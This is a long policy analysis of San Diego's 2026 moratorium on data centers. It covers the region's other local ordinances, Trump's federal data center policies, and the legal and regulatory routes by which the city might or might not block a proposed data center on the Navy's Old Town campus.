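### 180 days to write permanent rules

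If the 180 days for drafting began with the council's vote, they end on April 25, 2027. The moratorium initially lasts 45 days, a quarter of that time. Without an extension, the old rules would apply for about four and a half months while staff wrote the new ones.

Even a finished draft would take time to become law. San Diego's Planning Commission normally reviews zoning changes before the council votes on them, and an ordinary ordinance needs two council votes and a 30-day wait. Near the coast, changes to the city's zoning code also need certification by the California Coastal Commission, which can take months. The new rules are therefore very unlikely to be in force before summer 2027. A first extension to October 2027 would give the city about six months after the April deadline, which should be enough outside the coastal zone if the draft is on time.

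The county's experience suggests that 180 days is a tight schedule. County supervisors gave their staff the same amount of time in January, and the staff produced a memo that described the effects of data centers and listed options. City staff have to write enforceable rules in that time. They can borrow from the county's memo, but its forecast was for small data centers, so it is of limited help in setting requirements for one that draws hundreds of megawatts.

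The state's new disclosure laws should help, but the city must still decide how much water use, electricity use and noise to allow. A noise estimate is more useful to planners if the zoning code has a limit to compare it with, preferably one that accounts for the low, constant sound of cooling equipment at night.

The city's most important choice is whether to require a discretionary permit for large data centers. A discretionary permit would allow the city to refuse a project that was wrong for its site. Fixed standards would be faster and more predictable for developers, but it is hard to write standards that suit both a 5 MW building in an industrial park and a 400 MW one near apartments. The city could use both, with fixed standards for data centers up to 10 MW and discretionary permits for larger ones.

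San Diego also runs its own water utility, so it can directly limit the use of drinking water for cooling. It produces recycled water at two plants and could require large data centers to use it. But the recycled water pipes reach only parts of the city, and a system San Diego is building to purify wastewater into drinking water will compete for the same supply. Cooling that uses little or no water would avoid the conflict but need more electricity.

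### What the pause was meant to achieve

Gloria presented the moratorium as a way to set rules before data centers arrived. "We cannot allow a rapidly expanding industry to get ahead of the rules," the mayor said in a statement that KOGO quoted. The industry is expanding rapidly nationwide, but there is little sign that it was doing so in San Diego before October. The argument still has some merit, because one very large project could do more harm than many small ones, and the city would have only one chance to set conditions for it.

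According to KOGO, residents and local leaders feared that the Navy site data center would raise utility bills, strain the power grid and take land that could be used for affordable housing. City rules can address the concern about land more than the other two. The council could keep data centers out of neighborhoods where it wants homes and limit them to industrial zones.

The city has much less power over the other two problems. The state utilities commission sets SDG&E's rates, and the utility and the state's grid operator decide what equipment a large new customer needs. The city could require proof of an adequate connection before approving a building, so that developers wouldn't finish data centers the grid couldn't serve. But it couldn't decide who pays for a new transmission line. The rates required by SB 886 will probably do more to help residents with their electricity bills than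 anything the council adopts.

Critics focused on the limits of the city's authority. The day before the vote, Elmer (2026), in *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site*, reported that City Hall would be nearly powerless to stop the Navy site project even with a moratorium. Goldwasser (2026), in *San Diego cities push back on data centers*, reported that a political science professor told ABC 10News a month later that, more broadly, local action on data centers could have only a limited effect.

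If that is right, in practice the moratorium mainly affects the rest of the city, where it keeps other developers from getting permits for large data centers in industrial districts such as Otay Mesa or Kearny Mesa before the city has standards for them. The vote also put the council on record against the Navy site proposal while the Navy was still studying the redevelopment. That has some political value, since the Navy has generally sought the city's cooperation, but the council could have taken the same position with a resolution.

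It is unclear whether any company or trade group opposed the moratorium. A short pause probably has little economic cost if county staff were right that few data centers would come to the region. The cost would be higher if the ordinance also stopped upgrades at existing centers, because local businesses that rent space in them would have to wait or move their computing elsewhere.

### Three of the county's 18 cities

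Only three of the county's 18 cities, San Diego, Escondido and Poway, are known to have moved to restrict data centers by early December. It is unclear whether any of the other 15 considered doing so. About 1.6 million of the county's 3.3 million people live in these three cities, nearly all of them in San Diego.

The table also includes the San Diego County Board of Supervisors, which ordered a study for the unincorporated area but adopted no restrictions.

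| Date in 2026 | Government | Instrument | Scope | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 14 | San Diego County | Instruction to staff | Study of large AI data centers in the unincorporated area | Completed in July; set no rules |
| August 26 | Escondido | Urgency ordinance | New data centers and expansions | First 45 days ended October 10; extension unconfirmed |
| September 15 | Poway | Ordinary ordinance | Standalone data centers | Passed first vote; final adoption unconfirmed |
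| October 22 | City of San Diego | Mayor's executive order | Call for a citywide pause and permanent rules | Rules due around April 2027 |
| October 27 | City of San Diego | 45-day moratorium | Permitting, approval and development within city limits | Ends December 11 unless extended |

Only San Diego's moratorium was clearly in force in early December. Escondido's may have expired eight weeks earlier, and Poway's ban had probably taken effect if its council held the second vote on the usual schedule.

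Otay Mesa, one of the region's main industrial areas, is partly in the City of San Diego and partly in unincorporated county territory. A developer blocked by the city's moratorium could look at land a few miles east, where the county has no moratorium. The county could still refuse the project a Major Use Permit, but it would have to decide without written standards for noise, water and power.

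## President Trump's push to build data centers in America (July 2025 to November 2026)

On November 20, while San Diego's moratorium was in force, President Donald Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers in other countries. Andrews and Wegmann (2026) reported in *Trump Says He Will Penalize Companies That Build Data Centers* that he made the threat at a White House news conference, a day after returning from Asia, where he had met the leaders of China and Russia.

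Trump first said he would not let companies build data centers abroad, then said they could but would face "a tremendous tax." He presented the tax as a way to compete with China on AI. He gave no details and said he hadn't yet discussed the policy with his staff, according to *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026).

### The tax and the advice to towns

Trump said that if data centers went to other countries, "China will take all of them." That could mean that China would host them or get the chips inside them. The second reading fits the news better, because Rainey notes that advanced Nvidia processors had recently turned up in China despite a U.S. ban on selling them there. Under either reading, it is unclear how China would gain control of a data center in Canada or Japan.

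Trump would probably need Congress to create the tax. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs didn't authorize them. Export controls would be quicker. The administration could require licenses to ship advanced chips to foreign sites and then refuse to grant those licenses.

The threat applied to companies and put no legal pressure on San Diego, Escondido or Poway. Trump's advice to communities was "make them pay your community, but don't shut them off," as quoted in ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He said residents' taxes would fall and that data centers would build their own power supply, "so the electricity is going to go down."

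The point about taxes is plausible for a small city, even though the city would keep only part of the property tax. The point about electricity doesn't follow, because a data center that generated all its own power would pay nothing toward the utility's fixed costs and so wouldn't change other customers' rates. Rates might fall if it sold cheap surplus power to the grid, but a company short of electricity for its own chips would have little to sell.

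### Which projects Executive Order 14318 helps

The policy behind these remarks dates from July 23, 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up federal permits. The text, in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. That work can be training models, running them, simulation or generating synthetic data. A project qualifies for the order's benefits if it meets any one of four tests:

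- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The spending test makes almost no difference for data centers, because any facility that fits the definition already adds more than 100 MW. It matters more for the supporting projects the order also covers, such as power plants, transmission lines and chip factories.

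The 400 MW data center proposed in San Diego and the 300 or 330 MW project in Imperial County would each qualify if dedicated to AI. The 49.9 MW project in Monterey Park was too small to count as a data center project, so it would not have qualified, and a cabinet secretary could not have made it qualify by designating it.

The order tells the Commerce Department to start a program of financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It also tries to shorten or avoid environmental reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act. It directs agencies to create new categorical exclusions, which exempt types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment. The order also presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control to require a review.

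The order also directs the Environmental Protection Agency to ease rules under the air and water pollution laws and to find contaminated sites that developers could reuse. It directs the Army to consider a standard permit for construction that affects streams and wetlands, and it opens federal land, including military bases, to large data centers.

A developer with a private industrial lot in Escondido or Poway would gain little from these federal measures. The project might need no major federal permit, but it would still need zoning approval, building permits and, in most cases, review under CEQA, the state's environmental law. The order mostly speeds up federal steps. It does not change local zoning, and the San Diego area's restrictions apply to local steps.

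### On-site power and the ratepayer pledge

On March 20, 2026, the White House (2026) released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. The recommendations cover seven policy areas and include preempting, or overriding, certain state AI laws, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The framework creates no legal obligations, and ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) calls it a "congressional 'ask.'"

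The framework asks Congress to loosen permit requirements so that data centers can generate power on site, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Unveils AI Legislative Plan for Skeptical Congress* (2026). It also asks Congress to keep the cost of new data centers off household electricity bills.

These goals are compatible only if the data center stays entirely off the grid. If a 400 MW facility runs on its own gas turbines but relies on SDG&E when they fail, the utility must keep lines and generating capacity ready for a customer that rarely buys power. Other customers will pay for them unless the data center pays a standby charge.

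The administration has also tried to protect ratepayers through a voluntary pledge. Trump said large technology companies had pledged to "fully cover the cost of increased electricity production required for AI data centers," in remarks published in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2026). In July he invited governors and electricity companies to join the pledge, according to ABC News' *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026).

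The pledge is weaker than the rates that California's new law, SB 886, requires, because a household can't enforce a promise between a company and the White House. Generating power is also only part of the cost, and in San Diego the expensive part could be a transmission line. Patel (2026) reported in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that Congress was working on binding protections in the same week in July. Datoc and Green (2026) reported in *House bill would shield consumers from energy costs tied to data centers* that by September the House was preparing to take up a bill on data centers' energy costs. It is unclear whether the bill has passed.

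Trump greatly overstated the industry's electricity needs at the July event. In the transcript, Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026), he says it needs "more than double" the electricity the country produces. The United States generates about 4.4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, and using twice that would take about 2,500 data centers of 400 MW each, running at full load all year. The Lawrence Berkeley report estimated that data centers used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and projected 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Trump also said California had "brownouts and blackouts every weekend," but when the state's grid operator ordered rotating outages in August 2020, they were the first in almost 20 years.

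### Can Washington override a local ban?

Neither the 2025 permitting order nor the framework gave the federal government power to cancel a local moratorium or ban. In a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, Trump told officials not to propose preempting state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The March framework also let states keep their zoning authority over where AI infrastructure goes.

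Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to do more after the midterm elections. Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, that Trump already had the legal tools to override state moratoriums and should use them quickly. That seems too optimistic about executive power. A president can't repeal a city's zoning ordinance by order alone and would need to rely on an act of Congress. The Defense Production Act, an obvious candidate, mainly lets the government direct contracts and materials for national defense. Using it to replace local zoning would prompt an immediate lawsuit.

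Congress has much more power to intervene, and it has already done so with cell towers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lets local governments decide where towers go, but it bars them from effectively prohibiting wireless service and requires them to give written reasons for a refusal. If Congress passed a similar law for data centers, Escondido could still set noise limits and minimum distances from homes, but Poway's ban would be vulnerable to a legal challenge. It is unclear whether such a bill was pending in early December, but the Democrats who had just won control of Congress had little reason to help Trump pass one.

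States can override cities too, and California has done so repeatedly to get homes built. *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), from the libertarian and generally pro-development magazine Reason, doubts that states will do the same for something as unpopular as data centers.

A federal override would also undercut Trump's own advice. A town can get concessions from a developer because it can reject the project. If the federal government took away that power, the developer would have much less reason to offer lower taxes, a new park or quieter fans.

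### The national-interest argument

The administration's case against local refusals of data centers depends on three claims: AI is vital to national security and economic growth, the computing behind it should be on U.S. soil, and refusals would send that computing abroad.

The 2025 order calls AI data centers and the infrastructure that powers them essential to national security, prosperity and scientific leadership. The claim about AI's importance is well supported. AI is already used in intelligence, weapons and cyberdefense, so a country with too little computing power would be at a disadvantage. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of U.S. economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure overstates the net benefit, because much of the equipment was imported and some of the money would otherwise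 have gone into other investments.

San Diego's best reply to the national-security argument is that AI can be vital to the country without depending on any one site. U.S. data centers used an average of about 20,000 MW in 2023, by the Berkeley estimate. A 400 MW project would have added 2% to that, and would add a smaller share to today's larger total. Losing one such project would therefore have little effect on the country, while people living near it would notice it every day. However, every other city can make the same argument.

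The claim about U.S. soil is strongest for military work and the most capable AI models. American courts and police have authority over a site in the United States, whereas a foreign government could seize hardware in its territory or demand access to it. The claim is weaker for ordinary services, because companies put data centers near foreign customers to shorten response times, and some countries require certain data to stay within their borders. A heavy tax on those foreign sites could push customers toward Chinese cloud companies, which Trump said he wanted to prevent.

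Trump's record also conflicts with a blanket rule. On the day he signed the permitting order, he signed Executive Order 14320 to promote exports of American AI technology, including the hardware and cloud services that go into foreign data centers. Two months earlier, on a visit to Abu Dhabi, he had backed a 5,000 MW AI campus there with American partners. The administration could reasonably distinguish between foreign sites that the United States helps to secure and those it doesn't, but the November threat included no such distinction.

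The claim that refusing data centers sends them abroad has the least support. When New York State paused approvals of large new data centers for up to a year, Trump called it a "terrible decision" and said the investment would go to other states, such as Texas, according to a report carried by Webull, a stock-trading platform. Data centers refused in Southern California are also more likely to go elsewhere in the country than abroad. Nearby cities were trying to attract data centers when Monterey Park banned them, and a developer turned away from San Diego could find cheaper electricity in much of the country.

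Developers who move abroad could also face restrictions. Singapore and Amsterdam both paused new data centers in 2019, and Singapore didn't invite applications again until 2022. Foreign sites also need power lines and transformers, which are in short supply in many countries.

The claim would become more convincing if refusals spread far enough. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. ABC News described community opposition to local permits as a bottleneck for the industry. Even a project that stays in the country may be delayed by a year while its developer looks for another site. The administration would have a better argument if it focused on that delay, since China could gain ground even if no data centers moved overseas.

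### Forty-one ballot measures and one industry win

Local opposition had spread widely by the election on November 3. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction in 10 states, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's side won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Fortune counted 45 measures, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), but also found that the industry's side won only in Harwood.

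The measures varied widely in strength. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) draws on a tally by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections. Voters approved five full bans in California, Florida and Ohio, 12 partial bans in Kansas, Maine and Ohio, and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Two measures in Illinois only expressed opposition. Others set zoning requirements or required a public vote on projects above a certain size or level of electricity or water use.

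Alhambra's ban was on the same ballot. If Ballotpedia's tally included the ban, it must have passed, because Harwood was the only place in the tally where the restrictions lost.

Even Harwood's vote was a doubtful win for data centers. In the city of about 940 residents, 325 of the 430 people who voted rejected a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings for many kinds of large developments. The measure would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital, a Texas company, was already building there. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, said the requirements would have cost too much for a small city and objected to treating the result as a simple verdict on data centers.

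The 40-to-1 score still exaggerates national opposition, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. A poll is a better guide. Earlier in 2026, Gallup found that about 71% of U.S. adults opposed data centers in their area and barely a quarter favored them, according to The McDowell News' *Data center politics*. In July, opposition to AI data centers in California was nearly three-quarters, so Californians don't seem unusually hostile.

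San Diego, Escondido and Poway acted through their councils and put nothing on the November ballot. Poway's ban on standalone data centers resembles the partial bans elsewhere. San Diego's initial 45-day pause is much shorter than the six months in Maine, but the council can extend it to two years. The unanimous council votes were in line with public opinion, but they don't show how residents would vote if a developer offered their city millions of dollars a year.

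### Opposition in Trump's own party

Trump defended data centers throughout the campaign. In August he said that "the jobs are enormous" and that the taxes were too (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*, 2026). At the end of the month he declared "Let Data Reign" and said the facilities would make communities "successful and rich" (ABC News, *'Let Data Reign'*, 2026). He has a point about construction jobs, but a finished data center employs few people for its size.

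Many Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's push. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that candidates in both parties were backing away from projects their own leaders had courted for years. The McDowell News reported that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, issued new directives on data centers in response to the opposition. Trump had expected Texas to be among the states that gained from New York's pause.

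Other prominent Republicans had broken with the industry earlier. In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed letting local governments refuse large data centers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on a bill to protect households from data centers' power costs.

The San Diego area shows the same split. Jim Desmond, who started the county's study, is a Republican, and so are Poway Mayor Steve Vaus and the mayor of Escondido, although local offices in California are officially nonpartisan. Their objections were mostly about electricity, water, land and local control. Trump's promise that technology companies will pay their own way addresses part of the complaint about electricity, but it doesn't address the Poway council's wish to save the city's scarce industrial land for employers with more jobs.

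## Whether San Diego can stop a data center on Navy land

The day before the San Diego City Council adopted its moratorium, Elmer reported that the city would be nearly powerless to stop a data center on the Navy's Old Town Campus. That is right about the city's zoning power. California has more influence because state agencies regulate the grid connection and backup generators, even for a private company on federal land. The Navy could end the proposal by refusing to sign a lease, and Congress could forbid the lease.

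### Why city zoning does not bind the Navy

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state and local law. The Property Clause lets Congress make rules for federal land. A city therefore can't force federal agencies to follow its zoning, although federal law requires them to consider it when they construct a building.

Some state laws still apply on federal land. On some military bases, known as federal enclaves, the state has given up most of its authority, and state laws passed later generally don't apply. On other federal land, state law applies unless it conflicts with federal law. Land acquired by the United States since 1940 becomes an enclave only if the federal government formally accepts that status. It is unclear whether it did so for the Old Town Campus. The city should find out early, because the answer affects almost every state rule that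 might apply there.

### How the military leases land

The military usually leases land to private developers under section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The Navy may lease property that it wants to keep but doesn't currently need, if it finds the lease advantageous to the United States. The lease can run longer than five years only if the Navy finds that the longer term would promote national defense or serve the public interest. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind.

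An article on the website of the real estate brokerage Lee & Associates says the Old Town lease would be "at no charge." That presumably means no cash rent, since the new NAVWAR buildings would count as the "in-kind" payment described in the San Diego Union-Tribune's *Navy selects Manchester Edgemoor team to redevelop NAVWAR*.

The price depends on market value, so if a data center made the lease worth more than apartments would, the Navy should get more in return, such as larger or better facilities. That gives the Navy a reason to allow one. Allowing one could also give losing bidders grounds to object, because the law generally requires competition for large leases and the Navy chose its developers for a plan that featured housing.

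Another section of Title 10 requires the Navy to report a lease this valuable to the armed services committees in Congress and wait before signing it. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the project's leading opponents, sits on the House committee. Its members can question the Navy before it signs, but the committee can't veto a lease by itself.

Executive Order 14318, President Trump's 2025 order on data center permits, relies on this existing leasing power. It directs the secretary of defense to identify suitable sites on military installations and competitively lease available land for large data center projects that support the military's energy, workforce and mission needs. CoStar reported that the Army and Air Force had since moved to lease land in Texas, Utah and Alaska.

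The order makes approval more likely, but it doesn't require a data center in San Diego. The secretary decides which sites are suitable, and the Navy chose Manchester and Edgemoor 18 months before Trump signed the order. The public evidence doesn't fully support Representative Mike Levin's description of the project as "a data center pushed by the Trump Administration." The records that revealed the proposal showed the developer talking to utilities, but no request from the administration for a data center.

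A federal agency that wants a data center on its land can act quickly, as happened in Boulder City, Nevada. Developers had planned a solar farm and battery project on Bureau of Land Management (BLM) land inside the city. According to E&E News' *Nevada town battles Trump admin over data center*, they changed their application to a data center, and the BLM approved it without public hearings. The city could have to provide infrastructure and emergency services without getting any revenue.

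San Diego would probably have more success getting tax revenue from a data center on Navy land than stopping it. Section 2667 lets state and local governments tax a private tenant's interest in leased military land, and California counties routinely tax private rights to use public property. The city would get only a share of that tax, but it would have some money for fire protection and roads.

### A Navy data center or a private one

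The city would have the least influence over a data center that the Navy built for its own work. *Frequently Asked Questions*, on the Navy's project website, distinguishes a NAVWAR-only redevelopment, which Congress would fund, from the alternatives that depend on leasing. City zoning would not apply to the Navy's own buildings. State agencies could enforce only environmental laws that Congress has told federal agencies to obey, such as air pollution rules under the Clean Air Act.

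A commercial data center on the leased part of the campus, however, would need the usual state permits unless federal law overrode that requirement. Manchester and Edgemoor would not become part of the government by renting land from it, and a technology company that rented servers from them would be even further removed from the government.

The difference could become less clear if the Navy used some of the computing capacity. A data center that reserved 5% of its servers for NAVWAR would still be mostly commercial, but federal lawyers could argue that delaying it harmed national defense. The Justice Department has already made a similar argument in a Mississippi pollution lawsuit, where it said the private data centers involved were needed for national security, according to *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury in a Mississippi AI data center lawsuit* (Terrill, 2026).

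### What *Granite Rock* allows

The main Supreme Court case on state rules for private activity on federal land is *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987). Granite Rock mined limestone in the Los Padres National Forest, near Big Sur. The U.S. Forest Service had approved its mining plan, but the California Coastal Commission said the company also needed a state permit. Granite Rock sued, arguing that federal law barred the state from requiring one.

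The Court ruled 5-4 for the Commission. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion distinguished land use planning, which "chooses particular uses for the land," from environmental regulation, which limits environmental damage however the land is used. The Court assumed, without deciding, that federal law barred the state from land use planning on the mining site. It held that the state could still require a permit to enforce environmental limits.

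San Diego's moratorium looks like land use planning because it forbids a type of building regardless of how much noise or pollution it would create. A permanent ban would look like planning for the same reason. The city could argue that military leasing law is different from mining law and that the Court only assumed planning was off limits, but those arguments are a weak basis for stopping a project of this size.

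*Granite Rock* better supports rules about a data center's effects. A nighttime noise limit at the property line, or a limit on drinking water used for cooling, would have a better chance of binding a private tenant on the Navy site than a list of permitted zones would. The council should consider numerical limits like these when staff present permanent rules next year.

The city couldn't make those limits impossible to meet. The Court recognized that an environmental rule could be severe enough to amount to a ban on a particular use. The company had challenged the permit requirement before the Commission set any conditions, so the Court didn't have to decide how strict a condition could be.

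The Forest Service's own regulations also called for miners to follow state environmental standards, which helped California's case. A Navy lease might or might not include a similar clause. Asking the Navy to include one would take the city little effort and could prevent years of litigation.

The developers' best argument would be that the private buildings pay for the Navy's new offices, so a local rule blocking the data center would also interfere with a federal project. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on privately run immigration detention centers because the ban would have overridden the federal government's decision to use them. But those centers held people for the government, while a commercial data center would serve private customers, and the Navy could finance its offices with other kinds of development.

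### Who controls the remaining steps

The data center would still need an environmental study, power, water and permits for its generators. The city controls only the water and sewer service.

| Step | Who decides | Could it stop the project? |
|---|---|---|
| NEPA review | The Navy, with federal courts hearing any challenge | No, but it could delay or change it |
| Electricity connection | SDG&E, the state grid operator and the California Public Utilities Commission | Possibly, if it needs a major new power line |
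| Water and sewer | City of San Diego | Probably not, but the city could change the cooling |
| Air permits | San Diego County Air Pollution Control District | Only a design that breaks emission limits |
| Generator license | California Energy Commission | Yes, for a design that relies on large backup generators |
| Coastal review | California Coastal Commission and the Navy | No, but it could delay or change it |

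The Navy's 2021 draft study examined homes and offices, in buildings up to 350 feet tall according to Axios. A 400 MW data center would have very different effects, so the Navy would almost certainly need to study it and let the public comment before making a decision. But the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) doesn't require an agency to avoid the harm it finds, so the Navy could conclude that the data center would be noisy and polluting and still approve it.

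Opponents could sue if the Navy's environmental study left out something important, and a judge could make the Navy redo part of it. Such suits have been harder to win since May 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases.

Congress may weaken the review further. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would narrow several environmental reviews for energy projects, and it reached a procedural vote in the Senate on November 17 without a committee hearing, according to KIRO 7's *New legislation would allow data centers on public land* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington complained that she had received the bill only two days earlier. An earlier proposal, the Protect American AI Act, would have exempted data centers from key environmental laws. The environmental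 law group Earthjustice says it helped stop that bill in *How We Rallied a Big Coalition to Stop a Shady Data Center Bill*.

SDG&E generally has to provide electricity to a customer that pays the required costs, so it couldn't refuse to serve the data center just because the city opposed it. But it could say the grid wouldn't be ready for years. If the connection needed a major new line of 200 kilovolts or more, the utilities commission would normally have to approve the line after its own environmental review. The commission could reject the line if it found that the line wasn't needed or that a better alternative existed.

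The city has little say in that decision. It controls the streets that a power line might cross, but SDG&E has a franchise to use them, and state regulation of utility equipment overrides local zoning. The city could take part in the case and argue for a different route or for the data center to pay the full cost.

Federal ownership of the land wouldn't exempt a private customer from SDG&E's rates, so the special rates required by SB 886 should apply. Elmer (2026) reported in *This Bipartisan Bill Could Make Data Centers Pay* that a proposed federal bill could require data centers, including the one on the Navy site, to pay for their own power and grid upgrades. That requirement would protect other customers, but it would stop the project only if the full cost made it unprofitable.

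**Water and sewer.** The city could apply the same cooling water limits on Navy land as elsewhere, and its sewer staff could limit the salts and chemicals in wastewater from cooling towers.

Refusing outright to supply water would be harder to defend. California law lets a water supplier deny new connections during a declared shortage, but a city that kept connecting apartments and refused only the Navy's tenant would risk a lawsuit. The developers could also switch to a closed cooling system that uses very little water, though it would use more electricity and make the grid connection harder to get.

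**Air permits.** The air district's rules on diesel generators apply to private companies on federal land. Smog in San Diego County exceeds federal standards by enough that a facility able to emit 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source. A major source must install very strict emission controls and pay for cuts elsewhere that are larger than its own emissions.

If the data center's generators supplied its full 400 MW for 50 hours a year, engines that met only the federal standard for emergency generators could emit about 140 tons of nitrogen oxides, compared with about 15 tons allowed under the cleanest standard for large generators. The district could therefore force the developers to buy cleaner equipment, but it would have to issue a permit if they met every rule.

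The California Energy Commission licenses thermal power plants of 50 MW or more, including diesel generators. It has treated the backup generators at a large data center as one plant, which may explain why the Monterey Park developer planned for a maximum of 49.9 MW. The commission can exempt plants of up to 100 MW from full licensing, but a 400 MW project would be far too large to qualify.

This is probably the state's strongest direct control over the project. The commission would hold public hearings and conduct its own environmental review, and it could reject the project. Being on federal land doesn't automatically exempt a project from the commission's authority. In 2010 the commission licensed the Ivanpah solar plant in the Mojave Desert, which a private company built on Bureau of Land Management land with separate federal approval.

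The developers might avoid the license by using batteries. Four hours of backup at 400 MW would take 1,600 megawatt-hours of storage, more than six times as much as a 250 megawatt-hour grid battery. That would be expensive and would still leave the data center without power in a long blackout. It would also put a very large battery that could catch fire next to homes.

**Coastal review.** The federal Coastal Zone Management Act excludes federal land from the state's coastal zone. But if the project would affect nearby coastal resources, the Navy would have to show that it followed California's coastal program as far as practicable. The Coastal Commission could object, but the Navy could still proceed if it concluded that it had met that standard. The Commission could then sue.

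The city could also bargain with the Navy. In 1992, the city and the Navy signed a development agreement for the Navy's Broadway Complex downtown, which Manchester later leased. The agreement gave a city agency a narrow power to check whether building plans matched the agreed design. In 2010, a California appeals court held that the agency could consider matters such as appearance but had no authority to address the project's effect on the climate, so the agency didn't need a new CEQA study. For Old Town, the city would want an agreement that covered land use, a minimum number of homes and noise limits.

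### The Jacobs bill

On October 29, Jacobs and the region's three other Democratic representatives announced a planned bill that they said would stop the data center from moving forward without "local government consultation and approval" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Scott Peters, Mike Levin, Juan Vargas Announce Bill*, 2026). The announcement does not include a bill number or proposed text, and it is unclear whether the four have introduced the bill since.

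The most important word in the bill is "approval", because an approval requirement would give the city a veto that it doesn't have now. If the bill required only consultation, the Navy could listen to the city and still approve the data center. Congress can grant this veto because it controls federal property.

The text would need to say who could approve the project, because local approval could mean a council vote, a mayor's signature or an ordinary city permit, each with different consequences. An ordinary discretionary permit would trigger CEQA and the state's new disclosure laws. Those disclosure laws have little effect on the Navy site now because the city has no approval to withhold.

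The bill should also distinguish the commercial project from the Navy's own computers. According to Elmer, Jacobs said the bill would require local approval of "any data center" on the property. Text that broad could give the council a say over a server building for NAVWAR, which defense committees would be unlikely to accept. The announcement refers to a "commercial data center," which is a better limit.

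Even if the council had a veto, it might not use it. It could approve a smaller data center if the developers built thousands of homes first, for example, or paid for a new park. Peters's statement doesn't rule out such a deal. He criticized the developers for not explaining how a data center would benefit the community, build more housing or lower energy bills. Jacobs, by contrast, spoke of preventing its construction.

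The bill has very little time to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which it would have to be reintroduced. Its chances should improve when Democrats take control, but Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Adding the measure to the annual defense authorization bill is more promising. Presidents are reluctant to veto that bill over one local provision, and Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of it.

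Concern about data centers is bipartisan. Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026) reported in June that members of both parties were filing bills, after years of few proposals to restrict data center construction. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call (2026) that "local voters have got to have control over who comes in." But he was one of few Republican senators then pushing Congress to act, which he blamed on the influence of AI money.

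Support for local control also tends not to extend to federal land. A bill from Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, would prevent federal agencies from overriding local data center rules, but only on non-federal land, according to PolicyRisk's *Protect local control over data centers*. The bill would therefore help Poway but wouldn't cover the Navy's Old Town site.

Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed the opposite approach. Her bill would permanently ban large AI data centers on all federal land, including military bases, and remove existing ones, according to her office's *Rep. Tlaib introduces a bill to ban AI data centers on federal lands* (2026). It would keep such data centers off Navy land in San Diego, but it would also stop projects that some other communities want, so it is much less likely to pass than a provision about one campus.

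On November 18, Peters joined another California Democrat and two House Republicans in introducing a second bill, the Data Center Community Empowerment Act, according to the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *New Bipartisan Bill Will Empower Communities Facing Data Center Development* (2026). A Republican and a Democrat had already introduced a Senate version. If either version advances, the San Diego members could try to add their provision to it.

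### How far local action can go

The political science professor Goldwasser interviewed for ABC 10News in November argued that local action on data centers has limits. The Navy site is the clearest local example. The mayor, a unanimous council and four members of Congress oppose the data center, yet the Navy could still lawfully sign a lease for it. Local action is also limited because the state sets electricity rates and developers can move to another city.

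The best counterargument is that a local government can stop a project without having final authority over it. A developer needs a tenant, a lender and a believable opening date, and can lose all three in a long dispute. StratCap withdrew from Monterey Park when the city had only a temporary moratorium. Imperial County's pause affected a developer who had already spent more than a year seeking approval, according to California Planning & Development Report's *CP&DR News Briefs June 23, 2026* (2026).

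Those projects were on private land, where local officials could withhold permits. San Diego would have to persuade the Navy, state regulators or Congress to act. Some evidence suggests that local pressure helps. The four representatives announced their bill two days after the council's vote, and Jacobs cited the mayor and council's opposition as a reason for it. But Peters had spoken out against the project 11 days before the vote, so the council joined a campaign that members of Congress had already begun.

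Delay would probably hurt this project more than most, because it already has to wait for the Navy's study and lease, and a state generator license could add a year or more. The tenant might not accept that delay, even if developers with a 99-year lease did.
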